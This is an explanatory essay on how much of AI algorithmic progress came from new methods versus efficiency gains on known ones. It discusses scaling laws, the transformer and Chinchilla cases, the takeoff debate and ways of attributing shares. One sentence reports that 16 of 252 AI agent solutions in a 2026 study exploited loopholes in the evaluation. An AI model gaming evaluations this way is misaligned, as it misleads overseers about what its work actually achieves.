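# How much of AI's algorithmic progress came from new methods, and how much from making known methods more efficient?

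## What are the two kinds of algorithmic progress, and why do forecasters want the ratio?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that more computation does not explain. Developers improve these systems partly by spending more on larger data centres and longer training runs. They also find better ways to use computation, so that building a system of a given quality takes less of it than a year earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks this trend, and its *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as part of it, alongside better algorithms in the narrow sense.

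Algorithmic progress comes in two kinds. A new method does something differently or does something that was not possible before. An efficiency gain gets the same result from a known method with fewer resources, through tuning, engineering or small changes. Forecasters want to know how much of past progress came from each, but there is no accepted estimate of the ratio.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

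Most research on this subject concerns large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they then shape the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

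Published measurements mainly cover pretraining. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls the shortage of post-training measurements "especially egregious" now that developers put so much work into reasoning. But developers disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

Progress in pretraining shows up as a lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that typically gives the right token a chance of 1 in 37 has a loss of about 3.6. No model can reach zero, because nobody's writing is perfectly predictable. Researchers usually compute the loss on text they kept out of training, and call this the validation loss.

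When researchers train one kind of model at several sizes, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by roughly the same factor. That regularity is a scaling law. As a formula it reads L = A × C⁻ᵅ, where L is the loss, C the training compute, A a constant and α the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log C, so on a plot with two logarithmic axes the law is a straight line sloping downwards, and a larger α makes it steeper. (More careful fits add a floor for the unpredictable part of the text, and the line bends as the loss approaches it.)

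A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. Suppose an old algorithm's loss falls by a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute, from 4.0 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 3.6 at 10¹⁹ and 3.24 at 10²⁰. A new algorithm reaches 3.6 with 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The old one needs five times as much compute to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Ho calls this the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying the gain by the compute a developer has gives "effective compute", the amount the old algorithm would have needed to reach the same loss.

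If the two lines are parallel, the gain is 5 at every size, but their slopes can differ. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the new algorithm's loss by 12% and the old one's by 10%. With 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the new algorithm then reaches a loss of about 3.17, which the old algorithm would need about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to match. The gain has grown from 5 to about 8, though neither algorithm has changed. In general, the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power (new α ÷ old α) − 1, which is zero only when the exponents are equal.

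### A new architecture and a tuned setting

The standard example of a new method is the move from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and 2018. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. Anything it needs from the top of a page has to be retained through hundreds of updates, and the hardware cannot start on one token until it has finished the previous one. A transformer replaces this memory with attention, its central operation, which compares each token directly with earlier ones and draws information from the relevant ones. During training, it can process all the tokens in a text at once, which suits chips built for parallel work.

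Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and found that their scaling exponents differ. On the resulting scaling curves, Ho reports, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. So even in the cleanest case of a new method, the measured gain depends on how much compute people later use with it.

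Tuning a learning rate is near the opposite extreme. Each training step changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. If the rate is too low, the run wastes compute on tiny steps, and if it is too high, the run overshoots and may never settle. An engineer tries several values in short runs and keeps the best. The architecture and data stay the same, and the model only reaches a given loss sooner.

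Choosing a good learning rate can matter a lot for a single training run without tuning having contributed much to progress over the years. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that everyone in the field already knows to tune such settings, so they have been roughly right at any given time. Only changes in practice from one year to the next count towards progress, and careful tuning was already standard.

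Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, allows one large exception. Until 2022, developers made their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. The correction, known as Chinchilla, is hard to classify because it changes a setting, as tuning does, but its benefit grows with compute, as the transformer's does.

### The dispute between two schools

People were arguing about this before large language models existed, in a debate over "takeoff", meaning how suddenly AI might go from modest to superhuman abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the economist Robin Hanson argued for a gradual takeoff and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took up that position, revisiting Hanson's arguments in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the main opponent of both.

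Within that debate, Byrnes describes two schools of thought about efficiency. One holds that people who use machine learning for a task very quickly come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On this view, any large gain after that has to come from a paradigm shift, which means doing something different rather than doing the same thing more efficiently. The other school holds that there is always a very large stock of possible improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

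Byrnes leans towards the view that gains from making known methods more efficient soon reach a limit. Part of his argument is that the savings from fitting an algorithm to its hardware must run out, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity and nobody can store a number in less than one bit. He adds that much of this engineering only restores the utilisation lost when a company buys more chips and the traffic between them slows the work down. Figures that a commenter assembled under his post are consistent with this: utilisation was 30% of peak capacity for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

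That argument covers little besides hardware efficiency. There is no known comparable limit on how much better optimisers or variants of attention might still save. For those, Byrnes relies on the historical record, which he reads as showing less than a tenfold gain since 2018 once a well-tuned transformer was in place. He also warns that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy to other kinds of AI is not "terribly strong evidence either way".

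Byrnes's own interest in the question concerns a quite different, brain-like kind of AI, which he predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) will replace language models. He thinks that once this AI does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will be needed to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

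A long reply beneath that essay expects slower progress. It grants that much of a modern language model has a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, but notes that getting to today's systems still took many years of research. It adds that a new paradigm would arrive in a poor early version, which might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a while. These are good points, but they don't settle the dispute about efficiency. Those years of research also went into larger clusters, better data and further new methods, and the two schools disagree about how much of the gain came from refining the simple core.

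### What Christiano himself said

Byrnes only "vaguely" associates the school of quick ceilings with Christiano, and that caution is warranted. In the 2018 passage he cites, Christiano imagined twenty good graduate students from 1990 who get the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, but none of its AI. He found it plausible that in three years they could come close to the state of the art in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). That would be sixty person-years of work to cover most of what a whole field had done in nearly three decades. As Byrnes notes, this is a stronger claim than the school's, because Christiano makes no exception for paradigm shifts that are hard to find.

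Christiano hedged this claim, though, expecting that the students would probably not set any records but would end up within a few years of the best systems. His main doubt was whether there were too many small things to work out, rather than whether big insights were missing. If efficiency improves severalfold a year, a lag of a few years is a tenfold or larger gap in efficiency, which leaves a fair amount of room for the many small improvements that the other school believes in.

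Christiano's side of the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky fits the label even less well. He argued that the more people have already searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better. He also declined to count the move from LSTMs to transformers as a troubling jump, because its quantitative effect was not that big. One critic answered that hardly anyone had ever built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because they scale so badly, and that language models would have stopped growing without transformers. Christiano replied that this was a bad guess at what other researchers would have done instead.

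These remarks express doubt that single ideas produce sudden large gains, which is not quite the same as believing in low ceilings. The two views can support opposite forecasts. Byrnes thinks that methods reach their ceilings quickly and that a paradigm shift is still to come, so he predicts a sudden takeoff. Christiano expects few surprises of that size, so he thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely than not.

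### Why the ratio matters for forecasts

Forecasters with no interest in brain-like AI have a more immediate reason to want the ratio. If AI systems take over AI research, they may speed up one kind of progress more than the other. The company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The agents were very good at searching through optimisers, sweeping hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and combining known methods. They struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

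This is one small task and one generation of agents, and later agents may well be more inventive. But if the pattern held more widely, automation would speed up efficiency gains on known methods and leave the supply of new methods about where it was. If most past progress came from tuning and engineering, research should then speed up sharply, at least until the easy improvements run out. The speed-up should be much milder if most progress came from a few new methods. Most estimates put total algorithmic progress at severalfold per year, but that total doesn't show how much came from each source.

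A single innovation can account for much of that total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, with training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 13 months. Nearly all of that progress comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without it, the doubling time is vastly longer, so a forecaster who extends the 13-month trend is in effect assuming that advances as large as the transformer will keep occurring.

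Hardly anyone has tried to measure the ratio itself. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain Epoch AI's earlier estimate of total progress from 2012 to 2023. When commenters on Byrnes's post listed innovations missing from the study, one of its authors replied that the team knew of the Muon optimiser, techniques for handling long texts and reinforcement learning, and thought them important, but that they were outside the study's scope. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by the depth of the idea behind each, and found that shallow and moderate changes gave roughly 21x of a 31x speed-up. METR wanted to learn what public contests can reveal about the acceleration of AI research, and a contest that fixes the task and the target loss in advance gives little credit to methods whose advantage appears only in much larger models.

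## When does an improvement count as a new method?

Estimating how much progress came from new methods requires a rule for deciding which improvements count as new methods. METR judged improvements by the depth of the idea. Other writers consider how much compute an improvement saves, whether the saving grows with the size of the training run, or whether AI systems can now do something they previously could not do at all. The same improvement often counts as a new method under one rule but not another, and some of these improvements are large enough to change the estimate.

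### Curves and paradigms

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described one kind of progress as "shifting the curve", which means reaching the same performance for less money. With a 2x "compute multiplier", a developer who needed $10 million to score 40% on some coding test now needs $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x), and occasionally very large ones (about 10x).

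"Shifting the paradigm" means changing what developers scale up, or adding a new type of scaling. From 2020 to 2023, they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024, they began adding a second training stage, reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write out chains of reasoning and helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Companies had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains.

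The distinction between curve shifts and paradigm shifts is not the same as the one between efficiency gains and new methods. Amodei counted even clever changes to the transformer's architecture as curve shifts, and said that new generations of hardware have the same effect. Of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he called V3, a pretrained model, the real innovation, mostly for its engineering. He found R1, which added the new reasoning stage, much less interesting because it essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. His judgment of R1 doesn't extend to o1, but it does imply that a model can belong to a new paradigm without being original.

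The size of an improvement doesn't help much either in deciding whether it is a new method, because the size depends on which changes people count together. Thirteen improvements of 1.2x multiply to more than 10x if they don't overlap, and a company that puts all of them into one model looks to outsiders as if it made a single large advance.

Multipliers can also lead people to count the same gain twice. Byrnes gives the example of engineers who raise chip utilisation from 40% back to 60% after a purchase of new chips lowered it. They could fairly claim a 1.5x multiplier, but anyone who has already counted the new chips in full would be counting part of the same gain again. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains much of Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, a rate Byrnes finds unbelievable over seven years. A commenter objected that Amodei was describing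 the rate "today", and the wording of Amodei's essay supports the commenter, but double counting is possible at any rate of progress.

### Sorting by part of the system

Byrnes proposes five categories of his own:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture or the optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters)
- techniques that let a model work with long texts
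- "optimizations" fitted to a particular hardware and training setup
- better training data, including text that other models generate
- changes that he thinks nobody can really express as efficiency, such as reasoning, training on human feedback, and the ability to handle images or use tools

These categories classify improvements by where they sit in the system, regardless of whether they were new. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction are both in the first category.

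Improvements in handling long texts are hard to classify as either savings or new abilities. The original transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory demands left the chips almost idle. A 2019 variant of attention cut those demands but reduced quality somewhat, and later variants recovered most of the loss. Each step made a known operation more efficient, and together they produced models that can work through long documents. Byrnes thinks this was probably very important but does not know how to quantify it.

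### What a competent practitioner would recognise

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed a stricter rule in *Beyond Final Scores* because they wanted to know whether AI agents invent anything when they do research. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a search program or fine-tuning a small model, and kept each model's best of three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 252 solutions into eight categories, and the researchers checked by hand every solution it labelled novel.

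Li and colleagues classify a solution as "not novel" if a competent practitioner of the field would recognise its core idea as a known technique, however fast the solution runs. They do the same in doubtful cases. Changing settings and replacing a naive program with a textbook algorithm each have their own category. Combining known optimisations, even twelve of them, counts as "composition-stacking". Li and colleagues put 111 solutions under composition-stacking and three under novel approaches, while 16 exploited loopholes in the evaluation.

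The methods that practitioners recognise change over time, though. The rubric gives FlashAttention's technique as an example of a textbook method. FlashAttention, released in 2022, computes attention in small blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving data. Treating the technique as textbook is right for judging an agent in 2026, but a history of progress would have to classify it by what practitioners knew in 2022, when it might well not have counted as textbook.

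### The test for classical algorithms

Computer scientists who study conventional algorithms have a test that doesn't require judging originality. They count the steps an algorithm needs as a function of the size of its input, n. Sorting a list of n file names might take 0.5(n² + n) steps. For a long list the n² matters most, so they call this an n² algorithm and drop the 0.5, the leading constant. Halving the constant makes the program twice as fast at every size, while replacing n² with n log n gives a speedup that grows with the list.

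Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with input size. They applied this test to 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem, which they assembled from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers.

One of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families covers the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Two improvements within two years reduced that to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes n steps. For a list of a million numbers, Kadane's method is a trillion times faster than the first, ignoring constant factors. David Gries devised a different n-step method later in 1982, but Sherry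 and Thompson left it out because it was no faster than Kadane's, again ignoring constant factors.

Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. Even here, where everyone agrees on the definitions, the rate of improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem. With a thousand items, 18% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware, and with a billion items 43% had. The median family improved by 6% a year at the smaller size and 28% a year at the larger.

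The test also has drawbacks. Sherry and Thompson excluded methods that only spread the work across more processors, only save memory, or give approximate answers. A counterpart of FlashAttention would not qualify. A method with a better growth rate can also be useless in practice. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method of multiplying matrices involves constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation. To find out whether such cases are common, they reconstructed the full step counts, with constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The measured improvements hardly changed, so the simple test works well for most classical algorithms.

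### Scaling exponents as a substitute

A neural network's scaling exponent looks like the natural counterpart of the growth rate, and the constant A in the scaling law looks like the counterpart of the leading constant. By this criterion, an improvement would count as a new method only if it raises the exponent.

By that standard new methods may be very rare. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows, for several kinds of task and model. Better architectures moved the curves down without making them steeper, and the researchers had yet to find anything that changed the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a theory to explain this, in which the exponents follow from very general features of language models, such as the softmax function that turns a model's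 scores into probabilities. The theory predicts that, with the best balance of parameters and data, the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −1/6, and that changes to architecture or data alter only the constants.

If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are fixed, which they present as a hypothesis that needs more testing, almost nothing since the transformer would count as new. The later improvements could still be large. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the constant by 10% reduces the compute needed for a given loss by 47%, almost a 2x multiplier, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53.

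Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report evidence against it. They trained transformers that gain extra layers partway through training, and found that these models' loss falls more steeply with compute than a standard transformer's. The compute-equivalent gain was 1.55x at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8x at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7x at 10²⁵. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block, also raised the scaling exponent, but by less. The projection extends far beyond the data, although one model trained with eight times the largest compute used in the fit fell on the predicted curve.

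None of the ingredients was new. Researchers had been growing networks during training since at least 2015, and the rescaling was common in related models. This is a new method under the exponent criterion, but probably a combination of known techniques under Li and colleagues' rule. Classified by size, it is a medium multiplier at best on the scales tested so far.

Research on optimisers is just as unsettled. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model of learning and got a scaling exponent of about 0.31 with an advanced optimiser, compared with 0.12 with plain gradient descent. They leave open whether this difference holds for large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the optimiser affects how fast a model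 learns per step but not how much it can learn from each example.

Researchers can work out a sorting algorithm's growth rate from the program itself, but they can't settle these disputes by proof. For a neural network, they fit the exponent to a limited range of training runs, and the result depends on the text, the tokenizer that cuts it into tokens, and the tuning. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer, while the original Chinchilla study, with a different tokenizer and different data, got 0.154. A better architecture doesn't explain that gap. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference they measured. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers who studied growing networks earlier may have missed the change in exponent because they didn't tune each architecture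 separately at each scale.

### Seven cases

The table applies the four criteria to seven well-known improvements and adds Byrnes's category for each. Most of the entries on originality are judgement calls. The seven include mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many subnetworks but use only a few of them on each token, and Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR rated it a breakthrough.

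| Improvement | Original idea? | Size of gain | Higher exponent? | New task possible? | Byrnes's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes, though it reused attention | Very large, grows with compute | Yes, compared with LSTMs | Arguably, by making very large models practical | Learning algorithm |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | No, a corrected setting | Small at first, severalfold in large runs | Not a simple change of exponent | No | Learning algorithm |
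| Mixture-of-experts | An older idea applied to transformers | About 2x, perhaps 3x | Disputed | No | Learning algorithm |
| Muon | Yes | 40%, or about 2x by another estimate | Probably not | No | Learning algorithm |
| FlashAttention | Arguable in 2022, standard now | None in FLOPs, up to 3x in time | No | Partly, by making longer texts practical | Optimizations |
| Data filtering | Usually not | Up to about 3x between most older web datasets | Disputed | No | Data |
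| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | An old technique in a new place | Disputed | Does not apply to pretraining loss | Yes, long chains of reasoning | Not quantifiable as efficiency |

Only the transformer does well on every criterion. Amodei takes the transformer for granted in his essay, and gives only reinforcement learning as an example of a paradigm shift. The disagreement over mixture-of-experts is about evidence. Gundlach and colleagues treat its advantage as a fixed 2x, whereas Chen and colleagues cite work predicting that the advantage grows with the training budget.

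Chinchilla is the hardest case to classify. An influential 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had advised putting too much of any extra compute into parameters, and the models that followed this advice were oversized. Chinchilla corrected the mistake, which later researchers, according to Gundlach and colleagues, traced partly to the small size of the test models and a failure to count some parameters. The correction was retuning in the ordinary sense of the word, yet its gain is almost nothing at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and grows with scale.

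Suppose, as in Liu and Gore's theory, that one part of the reducible loss falls with the cube root of the number of parameters and another with the cube root of the amount of text. Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so a developer who increases both by the same factor cuts the reducible loss by 32% with each tenfold increase in compute. If a second developer instead grows parameters as compute to the power 0.7 and text as compute to the power 0.3, the part that depends on text falls by only 21% per tenfold increase. If both start from a good balance, the difference is small at first, but eventually the shortage of text accounts for nearly all of the second developer's remaining reducible loss. In between, no single slope describes the second developer's curve. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' description of Chinchilla as an improvement that depends on scale but is not an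 exponent shift.

Chinchilla is best classified as an efficiency gain on a known method, with a benefit that depends on scale. Whether an idea is new and whether its benefit grows with compute are separate questions. An estimate that treats every scale-dependent gain as a new method will misclassify the correction of a bad setting.

### How finely to look, and how far back

Even under a fixed rule about originality, whether a method counts as new can depend on whether we judge its parts or the whole, because most new methods consist largely of old parts. Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks before 2017, and the transformer dropped the recurrence and relied on attention alone. It seems much less inventive when its components are examined one by one than when it is considered as a whole.

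None of the three solutions that Li and colleagues accepted as novel contains a new basic technique. In one, an agent had to predict the next frame of a video, and it did so by estimating how things move and then correcting the remaining error. Both steps were familiar, but the solution counted as novel because the usual approaches would not have suggested combining them. Whether a combination of familiar techniques counts as an invention therefore depends on whether an expert would have expected it, not on how many techniques it includes. Li and colleagues classified doubtful cases as not novel, which suits a search for rare inventions by agents. In a history of AI, the same default would increase the share of progress credited to refinement.

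The starting date matters as much. A history that begins in 2012 includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while one that begins in 2019 includes only later changes to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows because the benefit of the 2017 switch to transformers increases with the size of the training run, and the comparison with ordinary transformers leaves that benefit out.

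## How are measured gains turned into shares?

Even if researchers agree on which past improvements were new methods and how large each gain was, they still need a rule for turning the gains into percentages, and reasonable rules can give widely different results. The percentages also depend on what is being counted. Forecasters mostly want the share of the gains that came from each kind of improvement, but people also count ideas, or the research effort behind them, and those counts give very different answers.

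### Units saved and log shares

In an invented example, training a model of a certain quality takes 1,000 units of compute. A new method cuts that tenfold and a set of tunings cuts it tenfold again, to 10 units, for a total saving of 990. The method's share of the saving depends on which came first, even though it cuts compute tenfold either way. If the method came first, it cut compute from 1,000 units to 100 and saved 900, or 91% of the total. If it came second, it cut compute from 100 units to 10 and saved 90, or 9%.

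Developers usually use such savings to train a better model rather than to reduce their compute, so we could instead count the effective compute they get from a fixed budget of 1,000 units. It rises from 1,000 to 10,000 with the first improvement and to 100,000 with the second. By this measure, whichever improvement came first gets 9% of the increase, and the later one gets 91%.

| What we count (invented example) | New method's share if it came first | New method's share if it came last |
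|---|---|---|
| Units of compute saved | 91% | 9% |
| Effective compute gained | 9% | 91% |
| Logarithm of the gain | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the log share, the logarithm of one improvement's multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. Here it is log 10 ÷ log 100, or one half. As long as no improvement changes another's multiplier, the logarithms of the separate multipliers add up to the logarithm of the total, so the log shares sum to 100% and don't depend on the order in which the improvements are counted.

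Log shares suit forecasting because they measure how many of the doublings in efficiency came from each source, and forecasters extrapolate doublings per year. Counting the units of compute saved is better for explaining why a particular company's computing bill fell, but each source's share then depends on the order in which the gains are counted.

A log share still depends on the amount of compute, so it means little unless the compute level is given. In the LSTM comparison, the transformer's gain was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Suppose, for illustration, that known methods also became 10x more efficient at both compute levels. The transformer's log share would then be 44% at the lower level and 59% at the higher.

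### When one gain changes another

When improvements interact, their log shares depend on the order in which they are counted. In a second invented example, improvement A alone gives 10x and improvement B alone gives 2x, but together they give 40x rather than 20x, perhaps because B is a tuning that works much better on A's architecture.

The base-10 logarithms of the gains are 1 for A alone (10x), 0.301 for B alone (2x) and 1.602 for both together (40x). If A comes first, its share is 1 ÷ 1.602, or 62%. If B comes first, A raises the gain from 2x to 40x, a factor of 20. The logarithm of 20 is 1.301, so A's share is 1.301 ÷ 1.602, or 81%. The shares differ because the combined gain is twice the 20x that the separate gains multiply to, and the extra factor of 2 goes to whichever improvement comes second.

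The Shapley value, a method for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages each improvement's share over all possible orders. With two improvements there are two orders, so A gets the average of 62% and 81%, about 72%, and B gets 28%.

That average is a convention. It gives every order equal weight, including orders that could never have happened, such as an improvement to attention arriving before attention itself. With two improvements, it splits the extra doubling equally between them. Splitting the doubling in proportion to what each improvement achieves alone would be equally valid, and A would then get 77%.

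The result also depends on how finely we divide the improvements. Suppose B consists of ten small tunings, and the extra doubling appears only when A and all ten are in place. The Shapley value now splits the extra doubling equally among eleven improvements, so A's share falls to 64% even though the technology is the same.

Averaging over orders also requires the result of every combination of improvements. With ten improvements, an experimenter would have to train and tune 1,024 models. A fitted formula makes it possible to calculate these results instead, which is why Shapley values are used mainly in statistical work. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used them to divide improvements in image classification between better algorithms, more compute and more data. The share credited to algorithms ranged from 25% to 71% depending on which two models were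 compared, and averaging over orders did not remove that dependence. The results did hold up when accuracy was measured on a logarithmic scale (log odds).

Improvements can also overlap, so that together they give less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9x for a combination whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x. Dividing the logarithm of each separate gain by the logarithm of the measured gain would give shares that add up to about 149%. The researchers therefore scaled the gains down in proportion to their logarithms, which assumes that every improvement overlaps with the others to the same relative degree.

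A recent dispute about a different share has the same structure. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this compute brings AI's share below 50%. In one of his models, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the log gain. But if the company bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could also credit AI with the whole doubling.

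### The unexplained remainder

All of this assumes a complete list of improvements. In practice, researchers usually estimate the total gain and the individual gains in different ways, and the individual gains don't add up to the total.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the total efficiency gain by fitting a scaling law with a time trend to results from past models. This is the source of the widely used figure that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The time trend shows how fast efficiency improved, but not what improved it.

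Gundlach and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the total from individual innovations. The ones they tested at small scales gave less than 10x combined, and others they found in the literature gave less than another 10x. These gains multiply to less than 100x, and even 100x would be only 46% of 22,000x on a logarithmic scale, so more than half of the progress had no known source.

The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a gain of 3,360x at the compute levels of 2023, where scale-dependent improvements have larger effects. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of that gain, or 72% of the full 22,000x. The 88% covers only the progress that the extrapolation explains. It holds for all progress only if the same two changes also make up 88% of the unexplained factor of about 6.5.

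An invented example shows how much the assumption about the unexplained remainder can matter. Suppose the total gain is 1,000x, of which a known new method explains 10x and known tunings explain 5x, leaving 20x unexplained. On a log scale, the new method's share is 33%, the tunings' is 23% and the remainder's is 43%. The share of all new methods could then be anything from 33%, if the remainder is all tuning, to 77%, if it is all uncounted new methods. Dividing the remainder in the same proportion as the known part gives 59%. I can't see a good reason to expect that division to be right, because researchers tend to test famous innovations, and the remainder probably contains more of the small, unpublished changes.

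Some of the remainder may not be progress, because the estimate of the total can be wrong. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Over eleven years, a 14-month halving time gives a total gain of about 690x, and a 5-month halving time gives about 90 million x. An improvement known to give exactly 100x would have a log share of 70% in the first case and 25% in the second.

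Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that the fit overstates progress about tenfold, partly because newer models also tend to use more compute. If so, the true total is nearer 2,200x, less than the 3,360x that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for. There would be no remainder to explain, and some of the estimates of individual gains would have to be too high.

### Counting ideas

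A simple alternative is to count innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from architectures and tokenizers to methods for spreading a training run over thousands of chips. Barnett marks 13 of them as ways to perform mathematically equivalent operations with fewer resources. Those 13 clearly make known operations more efficient, even if some of the ideas behind them were original.

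In a count like this, the transformer is one entry in 36, or 3%, and so is RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the signals inside a network at a steady size. The count also depends on whether follow-up work gets its own entry. Barnett's list has two entries for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead: one for the original paper and one for DeepSeek's version.

A share of ideas is still useful for some questions, such as how often researchers come up with something new. It doesn't measure a share of the gains, because a count weights every idea equally and a few innovations account for most of the progress.

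### Counting research effort

Effort looks more promising, since organisations presumably spend more on the research they expect to matter. Barnett estimated the total FLOPs of the experiments in each innovation's original paper to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. He concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

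In Barnett's figures, the transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while those for the original multi-token prediction paper took 3.85 × 10²³, nearly 10,000 times as much. All the entries with a FLOP figure add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, so the transformer accounts for less than 0.003% of that compute, which is clearly not its share of progress.

Much of the gap comes from when the papers were published. Barnett found that the FLOPs used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed hardly any compute. At that rate, a typical paper from spring 2024 would use roughly 600 times as much compute as one from mid-2017, regardless of its importance.

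The shares also depend on the unit used to measure effort. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOPs, mostly because they leave the mathematics of training unchanged and researchers could check them with a few short runs. But some of those runs needed very large clusters. One 2021 method for dividing a model among many chips required hardware with more than 5,000 times the capacity of the machine used for the transformer paper. That method accounts for almost none of the effort when it is measured in FLOPs, but a very large share when it is measured in hardware capacity.

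Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers, and the earlier research each innovation built on. He suggests that future work estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation. Even with those gains, the missing failures would be a serious problem for estimating what share of effort went into new methods. If researchers tried a hundred new architectures for each one that worked, but most of their tuning succeeded, published experiments would greatly understate that share.

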